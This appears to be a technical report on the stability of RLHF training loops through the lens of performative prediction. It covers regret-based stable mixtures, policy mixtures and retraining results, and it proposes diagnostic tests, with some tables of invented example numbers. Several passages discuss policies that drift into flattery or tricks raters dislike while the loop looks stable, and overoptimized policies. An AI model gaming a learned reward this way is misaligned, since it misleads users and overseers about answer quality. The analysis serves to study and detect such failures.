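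A mixture μ is a probability distribution over models. Deploying it means drawing one model φ from μ and collecting the data that this particular model induces. The mixture is stable if

E[ℓ(z; φ)] ≤ min_φ′ E[ℓ(z; φ′)], with φ drawn from μ and then z from D(φ).

The left side has each model predict its own data, while the right side has a single model φ′ predict all the data the mixture produces. The mixture's gap is the difference between the two sides, and it is zero for a stable mixture. A stable point is the special case in which μ puts all its probability on one model.

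Farina and Perdomo prove that vanishing regret leads to stability. If a deterministic algorithm runs for T rounds and each of its outputs φ₁, …, φ_T is given equal probability, the expected stability gap of this mixture is at most Regret_T/T. The loss must be bounded, but the distribution map can be anything, so it can be discontinuous and its sensitivity ε can be infinite.

### Why the proof works for any map

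Pick any model φ′ for comparison. Let dₜ be the expected amount by which φₜ does worse than φ′ on data from D(φₜ). The mixture's disadvantage against φ′ is the average of the dₜ. Nobody observes dₜ directly, only oₜ, the difference between the two models' losses on the data that round t happened to produce. The average splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ dₜ = (1/T) Σ (dₜ − oₜ) + (1/T) Σ oₜ.

The sum of dₜ − oₜ is sampling noise. A deterministic algorithm fixes φₜ before the data arrive, so the expected value of oₜ, conditional on the past, is dₜ. Each term therefore has a conditional expected value of zero. This makes the terms a martingale difference sequence, and their sum also has an expected value of zero.

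The oₜ sum to the algorithm's regret against φ′ on the losses it faced, so this part is at most Regret_T/T. The regret bound holds even when the losses depend on φₜ, so the proof doesn't use any property of D.

The theorem describes the average over many possible runs. For a single run, Farina and Perdomo prove a version with an additional error that shrinks like 1/√T and grows with the size of the model class.

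### The threshold example again

In the threshold example, the outcome is 0 if the prediction φ is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower, so refitting on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1. These models don't form a stable mixture either, because each prediction has a loss of 1, while a constant prediction of 0.5 would have had a loss of 0.25 on the same data. The gap stays at 0.75 however long the loop runs.

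If each refit uses all the data so far, then with squared loss the new prediction is the average of all past outcomes. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. From the third round on, every other prediction is 0.5, and the ones in between get closer to 0.5. The gap of the equal mixture is 0.24 after these eight rounds and 0.025 after 100.

No single prediction is stable here, but the mixture is approximately stable. Half of its models predict 0.5, which leads to outcomes of 0, and the other half predict just below 0.5, which leads to outcomes of 1. When zeros and ones are equally common, no single prediction does better than 0.5.

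This mixture is also nearly optimal, because 0.5 has the lowest performative risk, though stability doesn't ensure this in general.

Refitting on all past data is a classic online algorithm called follow-the-leader. If the loss is strongly convex with constant γ and its gradients have length at most M, its regret is at most

(M²/2γ)(log T + 1).

The resulting guarantee needs only one data point per round, far fewer than the finite-sample guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues.

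### Data that depend on the whole history

A mixture still presupposes a distribution map, because redeploying φ₃ must bring back the data that φ₃ produced the first time. Farina and Perdomo drop this requirement too. Let Dₜ be the distribution of the data in round t, which may depend in any way on all the models φ₁, …, φₜ. A run of models is a stable sequence if

(1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; φₜ)] ≤ min_φ (1/T) Σ E[ℓ(z; φ)] + o(1), with z drawn from Dₜ in round t,

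where o(1) is an error that goes to zero as T grows. In words, no single fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that actually arose. Any deterministic algorithm with vanishing regret produces such a sequence, and the proof is the same as before.

The argument allows warm starts and changes to the training settings. The paper describes Dₜ as depending on past models, but the argument only requires Dₜ to be the distribution of the round's data given everything that came before. Dₜ can therefore also depend on past random draws, such as the seeds that shaped a warm-started policy's weights.

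In the earlier example with alternating settings, the stable point moves back and forth between 0 and 2. Keeping φ = 1 in every round gives a stable sequence, because the data then alternate between 0.5 and 1.5 and their best single fit is 1. The loss is 0.25 per round. A developer who anticipated each change and alternated between 0 and 2 would have no loss, and that sequence is also stable. The definition therefore does not distinguish a loop that adapts to every change from one that settles on a compromise.

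Developers also can't use a stable sequence to choose which model to deploy next, because stability describes a finished run and the data in the next round could be entirely different.

### Does it apply to reward models?

Regret bounds translate directly into numbers of rounds. For the linear reward model from earlier, whose feature vectors have length at most 1, the table applies two bounds that Farina and Perdomo use. The numbers were calculated for this report and don't appear in their paper.

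| Method | Largest possible expected gap | After 4 rounds | After 15 rounds | Rounds for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit on all comparisons, L2 penalty γ = 0.1 | 28(log T + 1)/T | 17 | 7 | 2,500 |
| One gradient step per round, no penalty, ‖φ‖ at most 1 | 6/√T | 3 | 1.5 | 3,600 |

Giving every response the same score in every round would guarantee a gap of at most 0.69. The bounds therefore give no useful guarantee for the four rounds that Wolf and colleagues ran or the 15 versions of Meta's production loop. The actual gaps may be much smaller than the bounds, but in the threshold example the bound after 100 rounds (0.056) is only about twice the actual gap.

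Both methods in the table need a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) shows that no deterministic algorithm has vanishing regret on arbitrary non-convex losses, but a randomised one can. In each round, the randomised algorithm adds a random linear term to the sum of all past losses and deploys the model that minimises the total. This requires an optimizer that comes close to the global minimum. Suggala and Netrapalli consider this a reasonable assumption because gradient descent often seems to do well on neural networks in practice, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

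Their regret per round shrinks like d^1.5/√T, where d is the number of parameters. For a reward model with 70 million parameters, the smaller size that Wolf and colleagues used, regret per round would take about 3 × 10²³ rounds to fall to 1, ignoring constants. The result also assumes that the opponent chooses the loss without seeing the algorithm's current random draw, but in RLHF the policy trains against the reward model that was drawn.

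Better algorithms can't always find a stable mixture, because one may not exist. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives an example in which the outcome always equals the model's prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 − (z − φ)², which is highest when the prediction is right. Whatever the mixture, one of two fixed predictions, always 0 or always 1, would have had a loss at least 0.25 lower.

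The Bradley-Terry loss is better behaved. It is convex in the scores, and the nonconvexity comes only from the map from parameters to scores. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo prove that there are always mixtures with a gap arbitrarily close to zero. For any comparison model φ′, some mixture does at least as well, namely φ′ itself. The minimax theorem lets us swap the order of the two choices, so one mixture does almost as well as every comparison model at once. If a network could represent the average of any two of its scoring functions, nearly stable mixtures of reward models would exist, but ordinary training might not find one.

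### Which loops it covers

The follow-the-leader guarantee applies to refitting the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, which worked best of the variants Wolf and colleagues tested. The main drawback of refitting on all rounds is that the compute needed to train the reward model grows linearly with the number of rounds. Their method of sampling equally from every round approximates the same objective and avoids this growth.

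The guarantee does not apply to refitting on the latest round alone, which can alternate forever. This is a theoretical reason to pool comparisons across rounds, but the experiments show no sign of alternation, so pooling probably helped there for a different reason.

A stable mixture would also be awkward to deploy, because developers would have to pick one of their past reward models at random each time and serve the policy trained against it, which would sometimes be the overoptimized policy from the first round. Wolf and colleagues collect new comparisons only from the latest policy, because sampling from older policies would amount to reusing old comparisons at a higher cost. In practice, developers release the latest policy, but a stable mixture guarantees nothing about any one of its members. In the threshold example, the latest model is always at or just below 0.5, and on its own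 has a gap of at least 0.25.

Averaging the mixture into one model works only in the mild cases that the original theory already covers. Farina and Perdomo show that if ρ is at most 1, the mean of the models in a mixture is itself stable, provided that the mixture meets a slightly stricter condition than stability. In the threshold example, however, the mean lies just below 0.5, where all outcomes are 1, so its gap is about 0.25. The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't justify the weight averaging that Wolf and colleagues tried on neural networks.

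### A stable run of bad policies

The comparison with a fixed model φ′ holds the data fixed. It measures how well φ′ would have predicted the preference comparisons that arose, but does not account for the policy that developers would have obtained by training against φ′.

Suppose that in each round the policy adopts a new trick that raters dislike and uses it in every answer. For example, every answer is flattering in round 1 and padded with disclaimers in round 2. As in the earlier flattery example, comparisons between answers that all use the trick can't show that the reward model overrates it. The run can have zero regret even though raters would have preferred the supervised checkpoint's answers in every round.

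Once a policy has collapsed to one answer per prompt, it forms a stable pair with any reward model, and any later sequence of reward models is also stable.

Regret can reveal that a reward model overrates flattery only if the data include answers that don't flatter. If the developers mixed answers from the supervised checkpoint into every round, a reward model that overrated flattery would fit the data worse than one that didn't, and its regret would be higher. Regret therefore measures the reward model's quality only on the kinds of answers that the developers collect.

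### How few rounds could be enough?

The regret approach can take thousands of rounds. In their paper on deployments, Farina and Perdomo ask how few would suffice to find a stable mixture. They answer that, apart from smaller logarithmic factors, about

d · log(1/gap)

deployments are enough for a convex loss with d parameters, whatever the distribution map.

The algorithm keeps a region of candidate models. It deploys a model from the middle of the region, collects data, and computes the average gradient of the loss on those data. The gradient shows which side has a better fit, so the algorithm discards the other side. When the remaining region is small enough, the algorithm calculates the mixture's weights for the models it has already deployed, without collecting new data.

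In the threshold example, the algorithm repeatedly halves the range of candidate models. It deploys 0.5, gets only zeros and discards everything above 0.5. It then deploys 0.25, gets only ones and discards everything below 0.25. It goes on to deploy 0.375, 0.438, 0.469 and 0.484. Equal weights on the first and last of these six models give a gap of 0.008. Refitting on all past data takes about 360 rounds to reach the same gap.

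The reduction in rounds is largest when there are few parameters. A linear reward model with 1,000 features would need on the order of 4,600 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01. Farina and Perdomo prove that no algorithm can do much better for very small gaps and worst-case maps. They encode an ordinary convex optimization problem as a distribution map, so that each deployment reveals only the function's value and slope at one point.

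Each deployment also needs a lot of data. For the linear reward model with ‖φ‖ at most 1, a gap of 0.1, 1,000 rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the proof requires more than a million comparisons per round, whereas Wolf and colleagues collected 1,000.

The algorithm also doesn't suit RLHF well because it chooses models to narrow down the search, so developers would have to train full policies against reward models they had no reason to think were accurate. It also assumes a fixed distribution map. Farina and Perdomo leave the case where data depend on earlier models to future work, so the method is not known to work with warm starts.

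### Mixtures of policies

The same idea applies in performative reinforcement learning, where the policy is treated as the deployed model. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies mixtures of policies in environments whose rewards and transitions can both react to the policy in any way, and finds that randomizing is not always enough for stability.

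Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no fixed policy would have received more reward, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies produced. Local stability makes the same comparison but weights each state by how often the deployed policy visits it, rather than the alternative policy, so it tests whether small changes to the policy would increase reward.

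Local stability needs no assumptions about the environment. Hedge, an algorithm that multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's value, achieves it with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds. Sometimes, though, no mixture is globally stable. In Mandal's counterexample, an agent must survive a series of steps. One of two actions is safe, and it is the same one at every step. The environment decides which action is safe, choosing whichever is worse for the deployed policy.

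Suppose, for illustration, that the agent takes ten steps and survives an unsafe action 80% of the time. Choosing at random gives it a 90% chance of surviving each step and a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and no policy can do better against this environment. But a policy that always chooses the same action survives all ten steps for certain in one version of the environment and 11% of the time in the other, or 55% on average. Whatever the mixture of the two versions, at least one of the two constant policies would have survived at least 55% of the time in the environments that arose.

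Local stability doesn't capture this because it only covers changes to one step at a time. If each version occurs half the time, changing the choice at a single step gains nothing on average. The gain comes from making the same choice at every step, so that the choices are either all right or all wrong.

Mandal shows that limits on the transitions are enough to restore global stability, even if the rewards change in any way. If the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some fixed reference, Hedge reduces the global gap to a floor proportional to ε_P. A lower bound shows that no algorithm with limited data can avoid such a floor.

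### What this implies for text generation

Mandal doesn't discuss language models, so the following is an inference from his results. Transitions within a single reply are fixed (see the previous section), so ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. Only the reward model reacts to the policy, and however abruptly it reacts, mixtures of policies can come arbitrarily close to global stability.

If we treat the whole response as one action, Hedge has a familiar form:

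πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x) · exp(rₜ(x, y)/κ),

where rₜ is the reward model refitted after round t. This is the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective when the reference is the previous policy, so it is the warm start with a moving reference that came up earlier. The accumulation of old reward models that made its data depend on the whole history is also what gives it vanishing regret.

The guarantee is weak at realistic settings. Suppose the scores for any prompt span at most one point, and take any fixed policy at a KL divergence of K from the starting policy. By Mandal's proof, with the starting policy in place of a uniform one, the fixed policy's average advantage is at most

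κK/T + 1/(8κ).

For K = 100, κ = 2.5 and 5,000 rounds, the bound is 0.1 points. After 15 rounds, even the best κ gives a bound of 1.8 points, which is more than the range of scores. For κ = 0.0001, the second term of the bound alone is 1,250 points.

If a mixture is globally stable, no fixed policy would have scored higher on average across all the reward models that arose, but those reward models may share an error. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't affect the definition, because each reward model scores both of the policies being compared.

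In multi-turn conversations, the floor returns if users answer the same message differently once they are used to a model, because ε_P is then above zero.

### The notions compared

The table lists six notions of stability that could apply to an RLHF loop. None of them refers to the quality of the policy's answers.

| Notion | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Stable point | A fixed distribution map; ρ below 1 for refitting to be sure of reaching it | Refitting returns the same reward model |
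| Stable pair | A fixed transition map from the last data and the new model to the next data; ε(1 + β/γ) below 1 for convergence | Neither the data nor the reward model changes in the next round |
| Moving stable point | A distribution map for each round, with refits that contract towards the current stable point | The total excess risk over the current stable points is limited by how far those points move |
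| Stationary distribution | The same protocol every round, with independent random draws; further conditions for a unique one | The reward model keeps changing, but the probabilities of the possible reward models stay the same |
| Stable mixture | A fixed distribution map, which may jump; vanishing regret, which in practice needs a convex loss | No single reward model would fit the mixture's data better |
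| Stable sequence | Nothing about how the data arise; vanishing regret, as for the mixture | Over many rounds, no single reward model would have fitted the data that arose noticeably better |

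## What the framing still explains and how to test it on a real loop

One lesson of performative prediction, that a loop can settle without becoming good, holds for RLHF even without a distribution map. A loop can settle on flattering answers or keep changing while its answers improve. Developers therefore need to track both how much each refit changes the reward model and whether raters prefer the new policy's answers to those of a fixed policy, such as the supervised checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues tracked the gold score and the mismatch between learned and gold rewards, but not how much each refit changed the reward model, so their results are mainly about quality.

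The contraction factor ρ = εβ/γ also remains useful, but only for predicting the direction of a change's effect. Any change that makes the data less sensitive to the reward model, or makes the loss more curved, should bring successive refits closer together. For the linear reward model from earlier, the bound on ρ is 40,000 at κ = 0.0001 and γ = 1, which is too large to predict whether refitting converges.

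### Which changes should calm a loop

| Change | Expected effect | Evidence from repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Larger KL coefficient κ | Bound on ε falls in proportion to 1/κ for exact policies | None from Wolf and colleagues, who kept κ at 0.0001 |
| Resetting the policy | Removes the influence of earlier policies; need not lower ε | Reset runs kept improving, while runs that continued from the last policy did not recover |
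| Stronger L2 penalty on the reward model | Raises γ | None from Wolf and colleagues, who list no such penalty |
| Fixed reference comparisons, as a share α of the data | Multiplies ρ by 1 − α | Only indirect: old comparisons helped, but earlier policies wrote them |

Only the prediction about resets has direct support. Even there, the experiment measured gold scores, which can improve for reasons unrelated to ρ. The gap between learned and gold rewards also closed fastest with pooled comparisons, but that could be because the pooled dataset was larger.

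The fixed share needed for refitting to converge also depends on the size of the predicted effect. In the one-dimensional example with b = 1.2, just over a sixth is enough. With a bound of 40,000 on ρ, the fixed share would have to exceed 99.997% to guarantee convergence, which leaves almost no room for new comparisons.

### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

The original theorem covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also converge under strong feedback if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In one example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time of video x is

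a·f*(x) + b·h(x),

where f* is the video's quality (the stable signal), h is the deployed prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback. The platform refits by least squares, with a penalty δ on the squared predictions. The new prediction is

(a·f* + b·h)/(1 + δ).

Refitting therefore converges from any starting point if |b| < 1 + δ, and the limit is a·f*/(1 + δ − b). This limit is a multiple of the quality signal, so the predictions rank the videos correctly even when feedback dominates.

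With a = 1 and b = 1.2, unpenalized refitting diverges. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, the predictions converge to 3.33f*, and their distance from it shrinks by a fifth each round. The unpenalized problem does have a stable point, −5f*, but it ranks the worst videos first. If the platform deployed those predictions, the resulting watch times would match them exactly.

Hardt also shows how to recover b from three consecutive models. Starting from zero in this example, the first refit changes the prediction by 0.667f* and the second by 0.533f*. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 1 + δ gives b = 1.2. The method fails if the environment changes between rounds, because the ratio then reflects drift as well as feedback.

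If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead rescale each prediction to a fixed length before deploying it. Any positive feedback strength then leads to the right ranking, unless the initial prediction points exactly opposite to f*. Each round multiplies a measure of the angle to f* by at most b/(a + b). With 90% feedback and 10% quality, this bound is 0.9, so reducing the measure tenfold could take 22 rounds.

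When a and b vary over time, the effect of the starting model still fades as long as |b|/(1 + δ) stays below some fixed number less than 1. For example, the earlier loop that alternated between two settings approaches the same cycle between 2/3 and 4/3 from any starting model.

### What this means for reward models

The result also covers logistic loss, so it can apply to a reward model trained on comparisons. Let x be a prompt with two responses, and let h(x) be the score gap the deployed reward model assigns between them. Suppose the raters' log-odds of preferring the first response are s(x) + b·h(x), where s is their stable taste and b measures how strongly the deployed model has shifted their preferences. With unlimited data, the refitted gap is exactly s(x) + b·h(x).

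As long as the policy doesn't remove any comparison altogether, only b affects how the refits behave, however much the policy changes the mix of comparisons. If raters are fixed, b is zero and a single refit recovers their preferences, as in the earlier case of r*. If raters grow tired of whatever the last reward model scored highly, b is negative. At b = −0.5 each refit overshoots by less than the one before, while below −1 the swings grow.

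But the proof assumes unlimited data and a model class that can represent the refitted gaps. These assumptions fail when the reward model can only multiply length by a weight, or when the policy has stopped writing an alternative. Hardt's assumptions therefore exclude the main causes of instability in the earlier RLHF examples, where the raters never changed.

### Language models trained on their own text

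Hardt also treats language models retrained on a mixture of real text and their own output. The paper contains proofs but no experiments. Let P* be the distribution of real text, Pₜ the model after round t, and λₜ the synthetic share of the next training set. An ideal refit reproduces its training distribution, so

Pₜ₊₁ − P* = λₜ(Pₜ − P*).

With 10% real text in every round, the error falls to 21% of its initial size after 15 rounds. The real share can shrink over time and the error will still approach zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its initial size.

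Keeping all past data slows this process. If every round adds r units of real text and g units of synthetic text to a growing pool, the error after t rounds shrinks only like t^(−r/(r + g)). When 10% of the added text is real, halving the error eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already run. A fresh mixture with the same real share halves it in about seven rounds.

By contrast, pooling worked best in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The results differ because a model trained on synthetic text learns an old model's errors as correct answers, whereas a rater's label on an old response stays valid however bad the response is. The formula for pooled text would fit reward models better if they were trained on labels from earlier reward models.

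### Training on outputs that people choose

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, study a loop in which a model generates K candidates each round and a person picks one, with probabilities that follow a generalized Bradley-Terry rule. The next model trains on a mixture, with a share α from a fixed reference distribution and the rest from the chosen outputs.

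Selection can increase the total variation distance between two models by at most a factor of K. After mixing, the factor is K(1 − α), so the update is a contraction if

α > (K − 1)/K.

With pairs, the loop converges to a single limit at a geometric rate if more than half of the data comes from the reference. With four candidates, this result requires more than three quarters. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the loop converges with smaller shares and a finite number of candidates.

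Without reference data, the model converges to the outputs with the highest reward, so a tiny change in the reward can make it converge to completely different outputs. Suppose answers A and B have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99. The model eventually writes only A, but if B's reward rises to 1.01, it eventually writes only B. In practice, the switch would be slow. If each round compares pairs of answers and A and B start with equal shares, A's share reaches 52% after 15 rounds and needs about 900 rounds to reach 99%.

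With reference data above the threshold, changing any reward by at most η moves the model by at most

ηρ/(4(1 − ρ)), with ρ = K(1 − α),

in total variation, however long the loop runs. For pairs with α = 0.6 and η = 0.1, the limit is 0.1.

This stability can prevent most of the improvement, as a calculation from their update rule shows. Suppose the reference writes good answers 5% of the time and people always choose the better of two answers. Without reference data, a model that starts at the reference writes good answers 96% of the time after six rounds. With α = 0.6, it settles at 12%.

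The results apply only partly to RLHF. Zhao and colleagues retrain the generator while people's preferences stay fixed, so no learned reward model changes between rounds. The generator also learns by imitating the outputs people choose. A reward difference of 0.001 barely affects those choices, but with a small κ it can determine what an exact policy writes. A reference share that stabilizes imitation therefore doesn't guarantee a stable PPO loop. The results still support the general prediction that fixed data reduce feedback.

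### Measuring decoupled risk

Developers can measure decoupled risk with the comparisons they already collect. Let φ₁ be the reward model from round 1. The policy trained against φ₁ generates the responses for round 2, so the loss of φ₁ on the round-2 comparisons estimates its performative risk. The loss of the refitted model φ₂ on the same comparisons estimates a decoupled risk. Both calculations should use comparisons that were not used to train either model.

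Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Reward model | Held-out comparisons from | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | Round 1 | 0.50 |
| φ₁ | Round 2 | 0.66 |
| φ₂ | Round 2 | 0.58 |

The loss of φ₁ rises from 0.50 to 0.66 between rounds. Refitting removes 0.08 of that rise, so φ₁ was not stable. The other 0.08 suggests that the new comparisons are harder to predict, perhaps because the responses have become more alike. A developer who looked only at the total rise would overstate how out of date the reward model was.

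### Estimating the next loss without new labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate a reward model's loss on a new policy's responses by reweighting old comparisons. Each comparison receives the weight

w = π_new(y₁|x)·π_new(y₂|x) / (π_old(y₁|x)·π_old(y₂|x)).

The raters' choice probabilities cancel out of the weight because the same raters judge the same pair. Suppose the old policy wrote answer A 12% of the time and answer B otherwise, and the new one writes each half the time. A pair with one A and one B gets a weight of 2.4, and a pair with two Bs gets 0.32. The average weighted loss equals the expected loss under the new policy, provided the old policy gives every response some probability.

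This works poorly when the policies are far apart, because a few comparisons then carry almost all the weight. If, for example, the log weights were normally distributed, a divergence of 1 nat per response would reduce the 278,496 comparisons in the paper's summarization experiments to the equivalent of about 5,100 equally weighted ones. A divergence of 3 nats would reduce them to the equivalent of fewer than two.

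Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. Even if the new policy makes a pair exp(100) times as likely, its weight rises by only about 10%. Such weights are useful for training but no longer estimate decoupled risk. To measure that risk, developers would need either the original weights and policies that are close together, such as nearby checkpoints, or a small batch of new labels.

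The training method alternates between refitting the reward model with these weights and training the policy for another 100,000 samples. At each stage it also moves the reference for the KL penalty to the current policy. The table gives the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter gold model preferred to reference answers.

| Task and policy | Standard training | Three corrected stages |
|---|---|---|
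| Summarization, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summarization, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summarization, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summarization, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the data and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

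The moving reference alone seems to account for about two thirds of the gain. In a single-seed ablation, standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, standard training with a moving reference 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The ablation didn't include a reward model refitted with equal weights, so it doesn't show how much the weights themselves contribute.

Another way to avoid collecting new human labels is to generate labels from the policy's own answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) describes a method that samples ten answers per instruction and groups them by meaning. If one group is large enough, an answer from it is treated as preferred to one from outside it. The method then refits the reward model and restarts the policy from the supervised checkpoint. People preferred the resulting policy's answers to a reference model's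 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method, it did worse than PPO in three of four settings. The generated labels favor the policy's most frequent answers, so they can reinforce a common error.

### A branching test for the distribution map

Decoupled risk shows how well a reward model fits the next round's data, but not whether the reward model determines those data. To test that, developers can freeze one reward model and branch the loop from it:

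1. Train three policies against the frozen reward model φ, using the usual procedure and different seeds.
2. Train three more policies for each hidden argument, changing only that argument. For the starting policy, use the previous round's policy instead of the supervised checkpoint. For the settings, make a change that might really occur between rounds, such as 20% more steps. For the prompts, draw a new sample.
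3. Refit φ once in the usual way, and train three policies against the new reward model with everything else as in step 1.
4. Collect and label comparisons from all 15 policies, and fit a separate reward model to each set.
5. Compute each fitted model's score gaps on one fixed set of comparisons, and take the root-mean-square difference between models.

The spread between runs that differ only in their seed measures the seed effect. To measure the effects of the other arguments, developers compare averages over the three seeds. They should also fit a reward model twice to the same comparisons, because differences no larger than the one between those two fits can't be distinguished from noise.

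The distribution map is a fair approximation if each hidden argument changes the fitted reward model much less than the refit does. Comparing the responses instead of the fitted reward models would need no labels, but long responses from any two policies may be so easy to tell apart that all the branches look equally different from one another.

The following numbers are invented and measure differences in points of reward:

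| What changes | Loop A | Loop B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, through one refit | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Random seed | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Prompt sample | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Starting policy | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Training settings | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In loop A, the largest hidden effect is a sixth of the refit effect, so treating the data as a function of the reward model loses little accuracy. In loop B, the starting policy has 3.5 times the effect of the refit, so this approximation is poor.

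The table also shows that resetting the policy each round in loop B would remove the starting-policy effect, but the settings would still matter more than the refit. If the developers also fixed the settings, the seed effect (0.16) would still be almost as large as the refit effect (0.20). They could then either describe the loop as a Markov chain or collect each round's comparisons from four policies with different seeds, which would reduce the seed effect to about 0.08.

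A good result holds for only a limited number of rounds. If the refit effect in loop A halves every round, it falls from 0.60 to 0.075 after three rounds, while the hidden effects may stay the same size. If they do, the map is no longer a fair approximation near the stable point, where the theory's main claim applies. Developers could then say only that the loop had settled to within about 0.1 points.

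### Cost and limits

The test takes about as much work as 15 rounds of the loop. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, training a policy with 1 billion parameters took 507 minutes on eight GPUs and training a reward model took 42, so 15 branches would take about 137 hours. At the scale Wolf and colleagues used, they would take about 130 hours on one GPU. With 1,000 comparisons per branch, raters would label 15,000 comparisons. An automatic rater would be cheaper, but the result would hold for that rater and not necessarily for people.

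Three seeds can easily miss a rare failure, and changing one argument at a time misses combinations, such as a longer run that causes trouble only after a warm start. The test also covers only one reward model and its successor, so the map could still jump elsewhere.

A loop can pass the test and still fail to converge under refitting. If the hidden effects are small, developers can check for convergence by comparing successive refits, as in Hardt's method for recovering b. Movements of 0.60, 0.72 and 0.86 points would suggest a well-defined map with feedback too strong for refitting to converge. Developers also need to measure quality separately, because all 15 branches could produce nearly the same reward model and the same flattering answers.
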